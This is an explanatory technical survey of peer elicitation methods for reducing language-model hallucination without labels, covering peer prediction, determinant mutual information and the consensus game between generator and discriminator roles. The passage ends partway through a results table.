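# Peer elicitation among language models: reducing hallucination without labels or fine-tuning

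## Background: false answers, judging models and votes

Peer elicitation is a way to get more accurate answers from language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) without supplying the right answers. One model answers a question, several others judge the answer, and each judge earns a score based only on how its verdicts relate to those of the other judges. The idea comes from economics, where researchers had long looked for ways to reward people for honest reports that nobody could check. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) brought it to language models to reduce hallucination, calling their method Peer Elicitation Games (PEG).

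### Two kinds of false answer

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact. Chen and colleagues use the word slightly more broadly, for output that is factually wrong or that contradicts the model's earlier responses. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the other.

One kind of false answer is inconsistent. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Asking twice can reveal this kind of error because the answers do not match.

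The other kind of false answer is one the model gives every time it is asked. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's default answer to each question, drew 15 more answers with some randomness, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested nine open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

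Tan and colleagues then tested a standard detector that measures how much the sampled answers differ. Its score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the detector scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

Those are small models from 2024, but a later experiment had similar results. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from late 2025 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. Each model answered twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The share of questions answered wrongly, calculated by subtracting one set of published scores from another, fell from 28% to 9% for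 Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, and only from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Correct answers fell too, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. Unless a model misjudged whether its answers agreed, the remaining errors were ones it made twice.

### Why models guess

The two papers by Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two causes. The first lies in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Suppose that someone shows the model a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each, and sorts them by whether the model gives them a high or a low probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is tied to the mistakes in this sorting:

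$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays, the middle term is also tiny, because each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. So if the model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones, it will produce false ones, even when its training text contains no errors. By the paper's rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once.

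The second cause is how people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, some guess has a better expected score than "I don't know", whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, although it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

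Kalai and colleagues call guessing a dominant strategy here, meaning that it does at least as well as every alternative no matter what anyone else does. They propose changing the grading to include stated penalties for wrong answers. Peer elicitation keeps the grading and changes how an answer is chosen.

### One model in two roles

The same language model can be a generator, which answers questions, or a discriminator, which assesses answers, depending only on the prompt. Chen and colleagues give the generator a multiple-choice question that ends with the word "Answer:". They give the discriminator the question, one proposed answer, and an instruction to reply with A for correct or B for incorrect.

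The label probabilities come from the probabilities a model computes for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If a discriminator assigns 0.6 to the token A, meaning "correct", and 0.2 to the token B, meaning "incorrect", with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, dividing each by their total of 0.8 gives 75% for "correct" and 25% for "incorrect". The discriminator's policy is this set of probabilities over the labels, and the generator's policy is the corresponding set over the candidate answers.

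The two roles often disagree, even though the same model with the same knowledge plays both. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared them on Meta's LLaMA-7B. As generator, the model picked the most probable answer option, and as discriminator, it picked the option with the strongest "correct" label. On easy school science questions, the generator was right 68.2% of the time and the discriminator 52.5%. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the discriminator did better, with 40.4% against the generator's 30.4%.

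A model does not necessarily judge answers better than it produces them, so the two abilities have to be compared on each test. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing valid text is harder than recognising it, but the classifier in their theorem uses the model's own generation probabilities and has to detect random errors. A model acting as a judge reads a prompt and prints A or B, and the wrong answers it has to assess are usually plausible.

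Jacob and colleagues call their method for reconciling the two roles "training-free". Chen and colleagues claim that PEG is also training-free and that it works without supervision, which is a separate condition. "Without supervision" means that no example a human has marked right or wrong may influence which answer the method picks, though researchers still need an answer key afterwards to measure accuracy. "Training-free", or "without fine-tuning", means that the model's weights do not change, and the method adjusts only the probabilities it has read out of the model.

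A method can avoid fine-tuning but still need labels, or the reverse. Tan and colleagues, for instance, built an error detector that leaves the language models unchanged but trains a small classifier on their internal states, using answers already marked right or wrong. The two conditions apply only to the method itself, and most of the models had already gone through a great deal of supervised fine-tuning at the companies that made them. A training-free method may also need more than the text of a reply, such as token probabilities, which many commercial services do not reveal.

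### What a vote adds

The simplest way to use several judges is a plain majority vote: take the label that most of them give, with no scoring and no updating. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. This gain requires only extra queries. With five such judges, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If the three judges instead make identical errors, the majority stays at 70%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, with independent errors, voting among three lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

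Independent errors fall between the best and worst cases for a majority vote. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and no two are ever wrong on the same question, the majority is always right. If exactly two judges are wrong whenever any judge is wrong, the majority is right only 55% of the time, well below any single judge. The majority's accuracy therefore depends on how the judges' errors overlap, which their average accuracy doesn't measure.

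Self-consistency is voting among answers from a single model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method, which samples many chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The hope, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that many sound lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer while faulty ones lead to a scatter of different answers. When that happens, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% on school mathematics problems with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote among 40.

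Voting can only improve accuracy up to a point, though. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) show in *Best-of-∞* that as the number of samples grows without limit, the vote settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, more samples from the same model only make the wrong result more certain. These errors are closely related to the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted.

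Asking a different model might expose errors that a model makes consistently. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error just as consistently. This is encouraging, but the definition of a shared error is strict, and the second model is five times the size of the first. Komiyama and colleagues report a gain from mixing models on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. One model scores 90.0% in the limit of infinitely many votes, a weaker one 73.0%, and the two together 93.3%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain over the stronger model is one problem. Their procedure for setting each model's share of the vote also uses the correct answers, which a label-free method cannot do.

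### Independence, and rewards for judges

The 78.4% figure assumes that judges are independent given the truth, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, one judge's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. Their labels will still be related overall, because both track the same truth. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and two judges are each right 70% of the time on correct and incorrect answers alike. They agree when both are right (49% of cases) or both are wrong (9%), so 58% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin flips. Peer scoring relies on this extra agreement, which can be measured without an answer key. But shared mistakes also increase agreement. Two models that picked up the same misconception from the same web pages will agree more often, and nobody can tell from the labels alone whether extra agreement comes from accuracy or from shared mistakes.

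A plain vote gives the judges nothing to gain or lose. Once a judge's score depends on what other judges report, the judges are playing a game. The standard notion of a stable outcome in a game is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose two judges each earn a point whenever their labels match. If both label every answer "correct", neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the labels carry no information about which answers are correct. Labeling everything "correct" is not a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other players do, because a judge whose partner labels everything "incorrect" would score more by doing the same. A scoring rule that made honest reporting dominant would therefore offer a much stronger guarantee than one that only made it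 an equilibrium.

### The benchmarks

Four tests recur in this literature. The descriptions here follow Jacob and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Content | Format | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Easy and Challenge) | 7,787 school science questions | Multiple choice, usually four options | about 25% |
| MMLU | Exam-style questions across the humanities, social sciences and sciences | Multiple choice, four options | 25% |
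| GPQA | 448 very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Multiple choice, four options | 25% |
| TruthfulQA | Over 800 questions that invite common misconceptions | Free text in the tests of Jacob and colleagues | no fixed rate |

The Challenge part of ARC contains the questions that simple retrieval and word-matching programs got wrong. For TruthfulQA, Jacob and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model, ranked them, and counted the top one as right if its wording overlapped more with a list of true answers than with a list of false ones. This measure is crude because a true answer in unusual words can fail it.

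Guessing gives a different accuracy when the task is to judge answers rather than choose one. A discriminator that labels answers correct or incorrect by coin flip is right half the time. If it labels all four options of a question with one correct answer, it can score 75% by calling every option incorrect, but those labels don't help to choose an answer. Accuracy on labels is therefore different from accuracy on final answers.

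The models in the early work did poorly on these tests. LLaMA-7B, for example, scored 30.4% on MMLU, about five points better than guessing. Frontier models have since come close to the ceiling on ARC and MMLU, and the strongest of them now have similar scores on GPQA, so a gain on these tests is mainly evidence about small models. Frontier models are further from the ceiling on SimpleQA, where they must recall a fact with no options to choose from. GPQA, like most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, gives no credit for "I don't know", so a method can raise a model's score by improving its guesses without making it any better at declining when it doesn't know.

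## 2004 to 2020: rewarding honest reports when the right answer is unknown

If judges are paid for agreeing, two who label every answer "correct" without reading any of them earn the full payment. Paying for agreement can also give judges who did read the answers a reason to misport what they found. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an eBay seller with a stellar record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so if she earns money for matching the next buyer's report, she will hide her bad experience.

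Economists developed peer prediction to address both problems. It scores each report by its statistical relation to other people's reports, without an answer key. In this literature, a report is truthful if it matches the judge's private signal, meaning whatever the judge concluded before reporting. That signal can be wrong, so a truthful report need not be accurate.

### Scoring a report as a forecast

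Miller and colleagues illustrate their method with a product that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of reviewers and a poor one 45%. By Bayes' rule, a dissatisfied reviewer should put the chance that the next reviewer is satisfied at 54%, and a satisfied reviewer should put it at 71%. Since 54% is still more than half, a payment for matching the next reviewer's report would lead the dissatisfied reviewer to report "satisfied".

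Their method instead treats her report as a forecast about one other reviewer, the reference rater. If she reports "dissatisfied", the operator works out the 54% forecast on her behalf, and if she reports "satisfied", the 71% forecast. The operator then scores that forecast against what the reference rater reports, using a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating her real probabilities. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. For the dissatisfied reviewer, the expected scores are:

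$$\text{honest: } 0.54 \ln 0.54 + 0.46 \ln 0.46 \approx -0.69$$

$$\text{lying: } 0.54 \ln 0.71 + 0.46 \ln 0.29 \approx -0.75$$

She does better by reporting honestly, even though she holds the minority view. This remains true if the operator adds a constant to make the payments positive, or multiplies them all to cover the effort of reviewing. Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium whenever different private signals lead to different forecasts, which means that if everyone else is honest, a reviewer who lies lowers her expected payment.

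The method has two weaknesses. First, the operator must know the prior, meaning how common good products are and how often good and bad products satisfy people. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating this from past reviews, but a new set of questions has no past answers to estimate it from. Second, honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If all the reviewers in the example always report "satisfied", each scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34, and none can gain by changing alone. Honest reviewers average about −0.63, so they would all do better by agreeing to report "satisfied" whatever their experience.

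### Surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Dražen Prelec published a different solution in 2004, the Bayesian Truth Serum. The operator no longer needs to know the prior, but each respondent has to give two things: an answer, and a forecast of how many other respondents will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, who use the method to train a language model, write the score of a respondent who gives answer k as:

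$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} \;+\; \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here x̄ is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, ȳ is the average forecast of that share (a geometric mean), y is the respondent's own forecast, and α is a weight. The first part rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the respondents predicted. If 30% give an answer and the average forecast was 20%, everyone who gave it earns ln 1.5, or about 0.41, from this part. The second part rewards good forecasting, and is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise.

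This favours honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. In the product example, the dissatisfied reviewer expects 46% of the others to be dissatisfied too, but she knows that satisfied reviewers will forecast only 29%. The average forecast should fall below her own estimate, so she expects "dissatisfied" to be surprisingly common. If a very large crowd of reviewers is honest, she can expect about 0.15 from the first part of the score for reporting "dissatisfied" and −0.19 for reporting "satisfied".

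Prelec's guarantee requires an infinite number of respondents who share the same prior. Later versions work with small groups, but most still require forecasts.

The same pair of questions can also be used to choose an answer, through the surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in *Nature* in 2017. The rule picks the option whose share of the votes exceeds its forecast share by the most, even if most people chose another. Suppose 65% of a crowd say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the crowd's average forecast was that 75% would say so. "No" then has 35% of the votes against a forecast of 25%, so the rule correctly picks "no" (the capital is Harrisburg). The rule works here because the people who know the answer also know that many others will get it wrong. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* notes that it has an advantage over a prediction market,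 because it doesn't require the organisers to eventually learn the truth to pay out. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page lists projects that apply the approach to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting.

### Many similar tasks in place of a prior

It takes reports on many similar questions to tell whether two judges agree because both examined the answers or because both always say "correct". Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this multi-task approach in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a general version by Shnayder and colleagues, which rewards a judge for agreeing with a peer, then subtracts the agreement that their overall label frequencies would produce by chance.

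Two judges who always say "correct" agree 100% of the time, but their expected agreement by chance is also 100%, so they earn nothing. If half of the answers are correct and both judges are always right, they agree 100% of the time and their expected agreement by chance is 50%, so they earn 0.5 per task. The operator calculates chance agreement from how often each judge gives each verdict on other tasks, so it needs no prior.

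This approach relies on two assumptions. Each task must be an independent draw from the same distribution, and each judge must use one strategy for all tasks. Randomizing the task order makes the second assumption more plausible, because a judge then can't plan to treat early and late tasks differently.

Subtracting chance agreement also fails when two honest judges tend to disagree, as two diners with opposite tastes would. With more than two labels, a mechanism has to learn which pairs of labels tend to occur together, and the methods that learned this from the reports needed infinitely many tasks for an exact guarantee.

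Kong and Schoenebeck framed the problem more generally, proposing to pay each judge the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. The only requirement for this measure, as *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes, is that it never rises when a judge distorts their reports. Shannon's measure, the standard one, meets this requirement but contains logarithms. With a fixed number of tasks, the expected value of any payment is a polynomial in the probabilities of the possible pairs of reports, and a logarithm is not a polynomial. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no fixed number of tasks can therefore give an unbiased estimate of Shannon's measure (one that is right on average).

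### The determinant as a measure of information

The computer scientist Yuqing Kong found a measure that is a polynomial. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, calls it determinant mutual information (DMI). Take a table U that gives the probability of each pair of reports, with one judge's labels as rows and the other's as columns. DMI is the absolute value of the table's determinant. With two labels, "correct" (c) and "incorrect" (i), that is:

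$$\text{DMI} = |\det U| = |\,U_{cc}\,U_{ii} - U_{ci}\,U_{ic}\,|$$

The formula multiplies the probabilities of the two kinds of agreement and subtracts the product of the probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement. For two labels, this equals the absolute value of the covariance between the reports. DMI is zero if the reports are independent, and its maximum is 0.25. For example, if half of the answers are correct and two judges are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, both say "correct" 29% of the time and both say "incorrect" 29% of the time. Each kind of disagreement happens 21% of the time, so their DMI is 0.29² − 0.21² = 0.04.

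Now suppose that one judge garbles their private signals before reporting them. They turn "correct" into "incorrect" with probability a, and "incorrect" into "correct" with probability b. These probabilities form a stochastic matrix, meaning one with no negative entries and with rows that add up to 1:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1-a & a \\ b & 1-b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det S = 1 - a - b$$

Garbling multiplies the joint table by this matrix (transposed, because the judge's labels are the rows). The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so:

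$$|\det(S^{\top}U)| = |\det S| \times |\det U|$$

Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, the determinant of S lies between −1 and 1, and garbling can't raise DMI. A judge who flips 10% of their labels in each direction keeps 80% of the DMI, while one who always says "correct" (a = 0, b = 1) keeps none.

The same bound holds for any number of labels, by induction. Expanding the determinant along its first row gives a sum of smaller determinants, with weights that add up to 1, so if none of the smaller determinants exceeds 1 in absolute value, neither does the full one. The base case is a single number between 0 and 1. The absolute value reaches 1 only if S is a permutation matrix, which renames the labels one for one and loses no information.

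This argument holds whether or not the peer is honest, because the table U can describe the judge's private signals against whatever the peer reports, and garbling will still not raise the determinant. Kong therefore calls the mechanism dominantly truthful, meaning that honesty maximises a judge's expected payment whatever the others do, and pays strictly more than any strategy except a permutation if at least one informative peer (one whose private signals give a non-zero DMI with the judge's own) is honest. The definition needs this strict condition because a flat fee would satisfy the rest. Kong also proves that universal honesty pays every judge at least as much as any other combination of strategies. Judges who all say "satisfied" would gain nothing here, unlike in the method of Miller and colleagues.

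The proof assumes that the judges do not communicate, so that a judge's report depends on the peer only through the judge's own private signal. It also assumes that judges obtain their private signals without effort.

### From the measure to a payment

The operator sees only the reports, not the probabilities in U, but can count how often two judges gave each pair of labels. These counts form a co-report matrix M. Over n tasks with two possible labels, the determinant of M averages n(n − 1) times the determinant of U. Dividing it by n(n − 1) therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the determinant of U, which is the quantity the operator wants, apart from its sign.

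Taking the absolute value would remove the sign but create a bias. Two judges who flip coins have a true determinant of zero, but in any small batch the counts will usually be a little uneven, and the absolute value would turn each accident into a payment. Squaring the determinant has the same fault. Kong instead splits the tasks into two separate parts, computes a determinant for each, and multiplies them:

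$$\text{payment} = \sum_{\text{peers}} \det M_1 \times \det M_2$$

The two parts share no tasks, so their errors are independent and the product of their determinants is, on average, a multiple of DMI squared. For the coin-flippers, that average is zero. The average payment is never negative, but a single payment can be if the two determinants have opposite signs. Chen and colleagues use this payment for the discriminators in PEG.

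With two labels, the minimum is four tasks, two in each part. A part with only one task has a single 1 in its co-report matrix and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is always zero. More generally, with C labels, each nonzero term of the determinant needs C different tasks in each part, so the minimum is 2C.

This example has eight tasks, split into two halves of four. Each half has two correct and two incorrect answers, and the peer is honest and always right. In each matrix below, the rows are the judge's labels and the columns are the peer's, with "correct" first.

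| What the judge does | Matrix for each half | Determinants | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly and is always right | (2, 0), (0, 2) | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| Calls one correct answer "incorrect" in each half | (1, 0), (1, 2) | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Always says "correct" | (2, 2), (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every label | (0, 2), (2, 0) | −4 and −4 | 16 |

One mistake in each half reduces the judge's payment by three quarters. A judge who reversed the labels in only one half would get 4 × −4 = −16, so Kong has to assume that each judge uses the same strategy throughout.

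The payments are noisy when there are few tasks. If the tasks are drawn at random and each answer has an even chance of being correct, two perfect judges average 9 rather than 16 over eight tasks, because the halves are often unbalanced. A half with only correct answers pays nothing, however good the judges are. With the minimum of four tasks, two perfect judges earn 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Four tasks are enough to make honesty the best policy on average, but far too few to tell a good judge from a bad one. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how the variance of such scores falls as the number of tasks grows.

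### Reversed labels

Reversing every label scores 16, the same as honest reporting, because the score detects information and consistently reversed labels contain as much of it as the originals. This is useful in Kong's original setting. In one of the paper's examples, two people's answers tend to be opposite, with determinants of −6 and −4, and the mechanism still pays them 24 for the information each reveals about the other. In fact-checking it is a problem, because neither an honest judge nor one that already reverses its labels has a reason to switch. To tell whether the labels are reversed, the operator needs something besides the score, such as a few known answers or confidence that most judges do better than chance.

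The gap carries over to Kong's result about ranking judges. If the judges' errors are independent given the truth, the DMI between two of them splits into two factors:

$$\text{DMI}(\text{judge}, \text{peer}) = \text{DMI}(\text{judge}, \text{truth}) \times |\det(\text{peer given truth})|$$

The last factor is the determinant of the table that shows how often the peer gives each label to correct and to incorrect answers. For a peer who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of answer, the determinant is 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.4. When half of the answers are correct, a judge who is right 90% of the time has a DMI of 0.2 with the truth and therefore 0.08 with this peer. For a judge who is right 70% of the time, the two values are 0.1 and 0.04. Kong shows that, with at least three informative judges, expected payments therefore rank the judges by how informative their reports are about the truth, even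 though no one knows the truth. But a judge who is right only 10% of the time also has a DMI of 0.2 with the truth, and so ties with the judge who is right 90% of the time.

The ranking also fails if errors are not independent. A judge that is right 70% of the time and labels half of the answers "correct" always agrees with a copy of itself, so the pair's DMI is 0.25, as high as that of two perfect judges.

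### The cheap-feature objection

Gao and colleagues had already raised a related problem in 2016, in the context of peer grading, where students mark each other's essays. Theories of peer prediction usually assume that each judge has only one private signal about each item, but a student who glances at an essay can see its length, formatting and grammatical errors without reading it. Even if these features have nothing to do with quality, students can coordinate on them without communicating, because they can all see them.

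Under Kong's payment, graders can earn far more by both reporting an essay's length than by honestly reporting its quality. Suppose half of the essays are good, and honest graders are right 70% of the time with independent errors. Over eight essays split into two groups of four, two honest graders earn 0.23 on average. If half of the essays are long and both graders call an essay good whenever it is long, they earn 9. If length and quality are unrelated, a grader who reads the essays while the other only checks their length earns nothing on average. So once judges can see more than one signal, honesty about quality is no longer a dominant strategy. Kong's theorem still holds in its own setting, where each judge has only one signal to report or distort.

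Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every mechanism that uses only the reports, without prior knowledge of how the signals are distributed. For any two signals that the mechanism can elicit, one pays at least as well as the other, and the reports contain no information about which one the designer wanted. So there is always some situation in which the irrelevant signal pays at least as well as the relevant one. If observing the relevant signal also takes effort, there is always a situation in which every judge would be better off if they all used the irrelevant one. Judges may not coordinate this way in practice. Gao and colleagues cite some experiments in which people reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

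Kong and Schoenebeck replied in 2018 with a mechanism that also assumes that more sophisticated judges know the beliefs of less sophisticated ones. This is plausible for essays, since a student who has read an essay also knows how long it is, while a student who has only glanced at it doesn't know what a reader would conclude. The assumption is harder to defend when nobody knows which judges are more sophisticated.

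Gao and colleagues prefer to check some reports against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and pay a flat fee for the rest. If an honest grader earns 0.4 more than a lazy one on each checked report, and the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 0.1, then checking more than a quarter of the reports makes honest work the best choice, whatever the other students do. Adding peer prediction to the unchecked reports doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, and can increase it. Peer prediction pays students for agreeing with the group, so if the group is grading essays by length, the checks have to outweigh that payment as well as the effort of reading. Gao and colleagues show this for every mechanism of this type that they knew of, under some conditions on the scoring. DMI came later and was not among them.

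The objection applies to language models even though they save no effort by judging carelessly. It holds whenever several judges respond in the same way to an irrelevant feature, as two models would if both favoured long or confident answers. Spot checks could expose the problem, but each check requires a trusted label, so a method that uses them is no longer unsupervised.

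## 2023 and 2024: one generator and one discriminator seek agreement

The consensus game, published by Jacob and colleagues in October 2023, is meant to reconcile a single language model's two roles, generator and discriminator. It rewards the two players for agreeing, a kind of reward that peer prediction was designed to avoid. The game relies on the model's starting beliefs to keep the players from agreeing on something false.

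### The rules of the game

The generator and the discriminator play a separate game for each question, with a fixed list of candidate answers. In Jacob and colleagues' example, the question is where Barack Obama was born, and the candidates include Honolulu, which is right, and Nairobi, which is wrong. Each round has four steps:

1. A coin flip sets a hidden value, v, to "correct" or "incorrect".
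2. The generator sees v and picks a candidate, y.
3. The discriminator sees the candidate but not v, and guesses v.
4. Both players earn 1 if the guess matches v, and 0 if it doesn't.

The generator's policy, written π_G(y | v), gives the probability of each candidate for each hidden value. The discriminator's policy, π_D(v | y), gives the probability of each label for each candidate. Both players have the same expected payoff:

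$$u = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\sum_{y}\pi_G(y \mid v)\,\pi_D(v \mid y)$$

If the generator picks Honolulu for "correct" and Nairobi for "incorrect", and the discriminator labels them the same way, both players earn 1 in every round. They also earn 1 in every round if both swap the two cities. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so this false agreement is also a Nash equilibrium. The payoff depends only on whether the players agree, not on where Obama was born.

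### Starting beliefs

Jacob and colleagues deal with false agreements by making each player pay for moving away from an initial policy, which they read out of the language model. The generator's utility becomes:

$$u_G = -\lambda_G\, D_{KL}\!\left[\pi_G(\cdot \mid v)\,\|\,\pi_G^{(1)}(\cdot \mid v)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\sum_{y}\pi_G(y \mid v)\,\pi_D(v \mid y)$$

The discriminator's utility has the same form. π_G⁽¹⁾ is the initial policy and λ_G is the weight of the penalty. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities p differs from another set q. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all the options, so it is zero when the two sets are identical.

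The initial policies are not simply the model's raw probabilities. To get the generator's, Jacob and colleagues run the model twice, with a prompt that ends in "Answer:" and another that ends in "Incorrect Answer:". Suppose that the model gives Nairobi 55% and Honolulu 45% after the ordinary prompt, and Nairobi 75% and Honolulu 25% after the "incorrect" prompt. Nairobi is the more probable reply to both, so its lead after the ordinary prompt says little about whether it is right. Jacob and colleagues correct for this by dividing each probability by the candidate's total over the two prompts:

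$$\pi_G^{(1)}(y \mid v) \;\propto\; \frac{P(y \mid v)}{\sum_{v'} P(y \mid v')}$$

For the "correct" prompt, this gives 0.45/0.70 = 0.64 for Honolulu and 0.55/1.30 = 0.42 for Nairobi. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 60% and 40%, so Honolulu has overtaken Nairobi before the players make any moves.

The discriminator's initial policy comes from a similar division, this time across candidates, which corrects for a tendency to call everything "correct". If the model labels Honolulu "correct" with 80% probability and Nairobi with 70%, the division lowers these to 57% and 44%.

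### How the players adjust

The players then adjust their policies using piKL, an algorithm from 2022 for games with this type of penalty. Researchers had used similar penalties in programs that play the board game Diplomacy. In each round t, the generator computes half of the average probability with which the discriminator has matched each candidate to each hidden value so far:

$$Q_G^{(t)}(y \mid v) = \frac{1}{2t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi_D^{(\tau)}(v \mid y)$$

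It then combines this average with its initial policy:

$$\pi_G^{(t+1)}(y \mid v) \;\propto\; \exp\left\{\frac{Q_G^{(t)}(y \mid v) + \lambda_G \ln \pi_G^{(1)}(y \mid v)}{1/(\eta_G t) + \lambda_G}\right\}$$

The discriminator does the same with the roles reversed. The learning rate, η, controls how quickly the policies sharpen. Jacob and colleagues set both learning rates and both penalty weights to 0.1, so the denominator is 10.1 in the first round and close to 0.1 after thousands of rounds. The policies therefore start almost even and sharpen over time.

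In the long run, these settings make the generator's probability for a candidate proportional to its initial probability multiplied by e raised to five times the discriminator's average probability of labelling it "correct". A candidate that the discriminator always labels "correct" therefore gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over one that it never labels "correct", which is far larger than the initial 60 to 40 lead. In the example, both players start with a slight lean towards Honolulu, and each strengthens the other's. After 5,000 rounds, the generator picks Honolulu for "correct" about 99% of the time, and the discriminator labels it "correct" about as often.

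### How strong the penalty is

In the example, a penalty weight of 0.1 doesn't remove the false agreement on Nairobi. That agreement is still an equilibrium because the penalty for moving away from the initial policy is smaller than the reward for matching a partner that is certain. The players reach Honolulu because they start closer to it. With a weight of 0.2, Honolulu is the only agreement that is still an equilibrium.

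A theorem by Jacob and colleagues does limit how far the players can move. Over many rounds, the divergence between a player's average policy and its initial policy can't exceed roughly 1/λ. But when λ is 0.1 the limit is 10, and moving from 40% to certainty about Nairobi is a divergence of only 0.92. A limit of 10 would even let a player become certain of a candidate whose initial probability was 1 in 20,000.

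The convergence results are also weaker than they may seem, and they do not address whether the answer is right. piKL keeps each player's regret low, which means that a player would have gained little by using the best fixed policy in hindsight. Average play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed policy in advance. This is a looser condition than Nash equilibrium. The version published at ICLR in 2024 gives no formal guarantee that the policies themselves converge, although Jacob and colleagues report good convergence in practice.

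### What the game added

Jacob and colleagues tested the game on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. They ran 5,000 iterations per question and kept the same settings throughout. Besides MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, they also used RACE, which has reading questions from English exams for middle and high school students; HHH, which has 200 multiple-choice questions about helpful, honest and harmless replies; and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

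The experiments compared several ways to rank the candidates. Generative ranking uses the generator's raw probabilities, and mutual-information ranking multiplies these by the probability of the label "correct". Self-contrastive ranking uses the generator's policy before any play, and discriminative ranking uses the discriminator's. Equilibrium ranking uses a player's final policy. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly. Its last column shows equilibrium ranking with the discriminator's policy, and the generator's policy gave similar results.

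| Benchmark | Model | Generative | Mutual information | Self-contrastive | Discriminative | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | 30.4 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| | 13B | 41.7 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 7B | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 52.5 | 71.5 |
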